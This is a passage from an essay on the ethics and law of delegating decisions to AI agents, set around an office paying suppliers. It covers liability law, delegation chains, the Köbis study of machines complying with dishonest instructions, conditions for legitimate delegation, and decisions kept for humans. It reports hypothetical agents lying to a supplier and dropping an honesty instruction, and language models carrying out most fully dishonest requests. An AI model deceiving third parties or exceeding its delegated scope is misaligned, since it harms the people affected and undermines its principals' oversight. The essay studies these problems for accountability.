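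The tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system must respond to them. An agent could therefore meet it by following the partners' reasons for cheating a supplier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this consequence, and say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. The attack is still wrong, and her control makes her culpable for it. So a person harmed by a machine also needs rules about what its controllers may do with it, and usually someone to pay compensation.

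### How the law assigns the burden

English law generally makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employers were careful. If the clerk carelessly tells a customer that Harlow is bankrupt, Harlow may be able to sue her employer as well as her. The employer profits from the work, chooses who does it, and is more likely than the employee to have insurance.

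The rule that employers are liable for what their employees do at work doesn't transfer easily to a software agent. It applies only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, which software can't do. The rule also has limits when the worker is a person. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons wasn't liable for an employee who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues out of a grudge. If courts treated an agent's unauthorized actions the same way, victims would go uncompensated in many of the cases where the agent did the most damage.

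Courts can instead hold the company directly responsible. Blycha and colleagues cite a Canadian case from 2024, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, in which a passenger relied on wrong information from an airline's chatbot. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable. Similarly, Harlow can still demand its £4,900 from the office, because paying a forger doesn't settle a debt. Liability is harder to decide when a careful office's agent harms a stranger. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether anyone who deploys an agent should be strictly liable. They warn that strict liability could put people off using agents if they can't insure against it. But the insurance may not cost much. In the earlier example of 10,000 offices, it cost £360,000 a year, or £36 per office.

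Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, typically the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how a car drives itself. This company, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", must be competent, of good repute and financially sound. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat can't generally be prosecuted for how it drives, for example if it runs a red light. She still has other duties, such as insuring the car and taking over when it gives her proper notice. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw its authorisation, and it is a crime for the company to mislead them about safety.

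An injured pedestrian doesn't need to work out which of these people was at fault. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer pays her and can then claim the money back from whoever caused the accident. The arrangement provides compensation, someone to explain what happened, and a permission that can be withdrawn, but not always someone to blame, which Parliament evidently considered acceptable on the roads. If the car kills a pedestrian through bad driving and the company has been careful and honest, probably nobody will go to prison, though a human driver might have.

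### When the agent delegates to another agent

The British scheme works partly because one company answers for each car. An office's agent, however, may pass part of its work to another vendor's agent, which may pass part of that to a third. Suppose the partners tell their agent (A), "Hold on to cash until 31 March, but be honest with suppliers." A asks a scheduling agent (B) to delay all bills above £2,000 until that date. B asks a messaging agent (C) to write to each supplier and minimise complaints. C tells one supplier, Harlow, that the bank is having technical problems.

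A treated the task as one of scheduling, and so dropped the partners' condition about honesty at the first step. C then chose an excuse that was likely to prevent complaints, although nobody had asked for a lie. If each handover independently has a 95% chance of preserving a given condition, the condition has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of surviving five handovers.

Tomašev and colleagues trace this problem to the zone of indifference, in which a delegatee doesn't question its instructions. In a long chain, each agent may act as "an unthinking router", passing on an instruction that looks harmless by itself. Their remedy is for agents to stop and ask about ambiguous requests, but this may not help here, because C never saw the partners' instruction and so may not notice any ambiguity. Capable agents can also make the problem worse by overestimating the agents they delegate to. Tomašev and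 colleagues compare this to senior doctors who give juniors incomplete instructions, and to juniors who don't dare to object.

Accountability weakens along with the intention. Harlow complains to the office, which blames A's vendor, which blames C's vendor, which points out that C followed its instructions. The log may not settle the dispute. Blycha and colleagues observe that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had permission to connect, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They propose a register that ties each agent to an identified person or company, with legal terms that software checks whenever the agent acts. Harlow could then find out whom to complain to, but only if someone had registered the agent.

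By an old default rule of the common law, people who hold delegated authority may not delegate it further without permission. The office could apply the same rule to its agent, or allow further delegation only if the original instruction is passed on with the task and each agent gets no more power than the one before it. Wang and Liu recommend records that show how human choices, such as objectives and thresholds, shaped the system's behaviour, and that let an investigator trace an outcome back to the human decisions behind it. They point out that this doesn't require a complete explanation of a model's internal reasoning. For Harlow's letter, an investigator would only need to find where "be honest" was dropped from the instructions.

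### Asking a machine to cheat

The partners in this example wanted an honest agent, but other delegators may be glad to have one that does something they wouldn't do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a die-rolling game. Participants privately saw the results of ten rolls and reported them, earning the reported number in cents for each roll. An honest participant would earn 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a six would earn 60.

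In one study, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it's a two, report a two". Others trained the machine by picking a set of example reports, which could be honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Approximate share who were honest |
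|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Through a machine, with a rule for each roll | 75% |
| Through a machine, by choosing training examples | 50% |
| Through a machine, by setting a dial | 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar among those who did. The pattern also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers directly, which matters because moving a dial a little towards profit may feel more like playing with a setting than lying. The stakes were tiny, however. The researchers think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats, and a dial lets them ask for profit and leave the machine to work out how to get it. This can't be the whole explanation, because even people who had to write explicit rules were less honest than those who reported for themselves, which the researchers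 hadn't expected.

Offices usually give agents written instructions, and these produced less cheating than the dial did. When 390 participants wrote instructions for the die game, they judged that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty, while independent readers put the share at 40%. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked other people to, but the machines complied more often. In this game and another about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of fully dishonest instructions, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game.

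If 1,000 people each gave a fully dishonest instruction, 600 to 750 human agents would fail to carry it out, compared with 50 to 400 machines. Warnings in the models' instructions usually helped. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the participant's own message. A general reminder about honesty helped less. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so these figures may not apply to current agents.

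These results concern the delegator at least as much as the machine. The instruction "Get our late-payment charges down" sets a goal without saying how to reach it. A manager who writes it may not be thinking of lies, but she hasn't ruled them out, and if one works she may prefer not to know. A clerk might ask whether she really meant the instruction, but she can't assume that the agent will. She should therefore say what the agent may not do to reach the goal, in terms specific to the task, such as "don't give a supplier a false reason for a delay". She should also read some of the letters it sends. Leaving the method open doesn't excuse her, because that was her decision.

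### When delegation is legitimate

Even if an agent is reliable, insured and honestly instructed, it remains an open question whether the office may delegate to it. Braun (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, complains that discussions of responsible AI concentrate on making automated decisions better and neglect the question of when, why and how people should hand decisions over. He considers delegation a political question because it affects people who had no part in the choice.

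In the 2026 workshop paper *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu proposes five conditions. The table's examples apply them to office work.

| Condition | What it requires | How the office could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | The user decides what to delegate and can take it back | An update lets the agent send email by default |
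| Bounded scope | There are clear limits on what the system may do alone | The agent moves from paying suppliers to negotiating with them |
| Intelligible oversight | The user can find out what the system did, why, and on whose authority | The log lists payments but not the instructions behind them |
| Contestability | The user can interrupt, revise or reverse an action | Payments leave before anyone can object |
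| Preserved human capacities | People keep the understanding and practice they need to supervise | After two years, nobody in the office can match an invoice by hand |

The first four conditions resemble what a sensible office would want for safety anyway. But Mateescu argues that an office, which might meet a safety target without them, would still be doing something wrong. If an update gives the agent new powers and the agent happens to use them well, the office has benefited, but nobody there decided to grant those powers.

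The fifth condition is the most debatable. Hardly anyone thinks that calculator users must keep practising long division. The condition is convincing when a person still has to supervise the work or take over, but much less so when another reliable machine could. Mateescu supports it partly with a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking, though the paper acknowledges that the survey didn't study delegation to agents. The suggested safeguards include asking users to confirm actions, which may not help much, since people can do this repeatedly without learning anything. Having the manager process a batch of invoices each week without the agent would do more to maintain skill.

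The conditions also have a serious omission. They protect the agency of the user, here the office, but not Harlow's. Harlow didn't authorize the agent, can't see its log and can't reverse its decisions. To be legitimate towards Harlow, the delegation would have to include at least a way to reach a person with the power to correct mistakes, and perhaps notice that a machine is making the decisions. If a decision is serious enough, the person it affects might object to a machine making it at all.

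### Decisions reserved for people

Some people believe that certain decisions should stay with people however well machines perform. Lethal force is the usual test case. The belief is meant to hold even if soldiers wrongly attack civilians in four strikes out of a hundred and an autonomous weapon would do so in one. Over 1,000 strikes, leaving the decision to soldiers would then mean 30 more wrongful attacks, and the victims could fairly ask why they should die so that someone can be held responsible for their deaths. Nobody has evidence for figures like these, and it would be very hard to get because enemies change their behaviour to deceive the weapon.

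Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and respect* (2016), where he considered whether killing by machine fails to respect the humanity of the enemy. He acknowledged that the strongest form of this objection assumes that the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only the means by which a commander kills, the objection depends on conventions about what respect requires. Sparrow thought that these conventions were still strong enough to justify a ban. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a response in the same journal with the same main title, calls the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. It is hard to see how an artillery shell fired at people beyond the horizon shows them more respect than an autonomous weapon does. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* likewise argues that autonomous weapons aren't morally problematic in principle.

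A better argument for keeping people involved is that they can refuse. A government that wants to massacre protesters needs thousands of soldiers to go along with it, and some may not. It might need only a few people to command thousands of autonomous weapons. Köbis and colleagues' results are consistent with this argument, although refusing to cheat for a few cents is very different from refusing to shoot. More accurate weapons would make the danger worse, since they would be better at carrying out the order. Engineers could build weapons that refuse unlawful orders, but the government that buys them might be able to remove that feature.

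This argument doesn't require a soldier to approve every shot. A naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles is little use for oppressing anyone, and a person would often be too slow to approve each shot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that the weapons of 2018 could meet their conditions on a confused battlefield, but left open whether future ones might in the right kind of operation. People should keep the decision about whom to attack, where and for how long, and enough of them should share in it for a refusal to matter.

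Criminal sentencing raises a different problem, because it isn't clear what it would mean for a machine to perform well. Researchers can check whether a program predicts reoffending, but they can't check its sentences against a record of what each defendant deserved. The main argument for using a machine is consistency. One judge may give a burglar 12 months while another, harsher by temperament, gives a similar burglar 30, and the second burglar has good reason to prefer a program. A judge may also be harsher to some groups without realizing it. Testers could look for this bias in a program by running the same case a thousand times and changing only the defendant's race, which they can't do with a judge.

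But a sentence is also a public condemnation, so it matters who delivers it. The defendant can address a judge who might be moved by what he says, and the judge has to give reasons under her own name. A program can also produce reasons, perhaps better ones, but it has no standing in the community to condemn anybody, and if it passes the sentence, nobody has to live with having sent the man to prison. Lovén similarly distinguishes competent judgement, which AI is making easy to obtain, from legitimacy, the social authority that makes a judgement binding. American courts have tried to limit the role of programs in sentencing. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a program's risk score, but not to use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

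The argument for reserving sentencing for human judges seems stronger than the one about respect in war, because a person's judgement is part of what a sentence is supposed to be. But the argument depends on the judge really deciding. If she approves the program's proposal in 98% of cases after two minutes' reading, the program is in effect deciding the sentences. The argument also depends on social expectations that could change. If most defendants chose the program when given the choice, it would be hard to keep insisting on judges for their sake.

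Choosing which supplier the office leaves unpaid until next month is a small decision of this kind. Even if the agent would choose better, Harlow's owner could reasonably expect one of the partners to make the choice and ring her. If the decision comes up twice a month and takes half an hour each time, the partners would spend an hour a month by keeping it.
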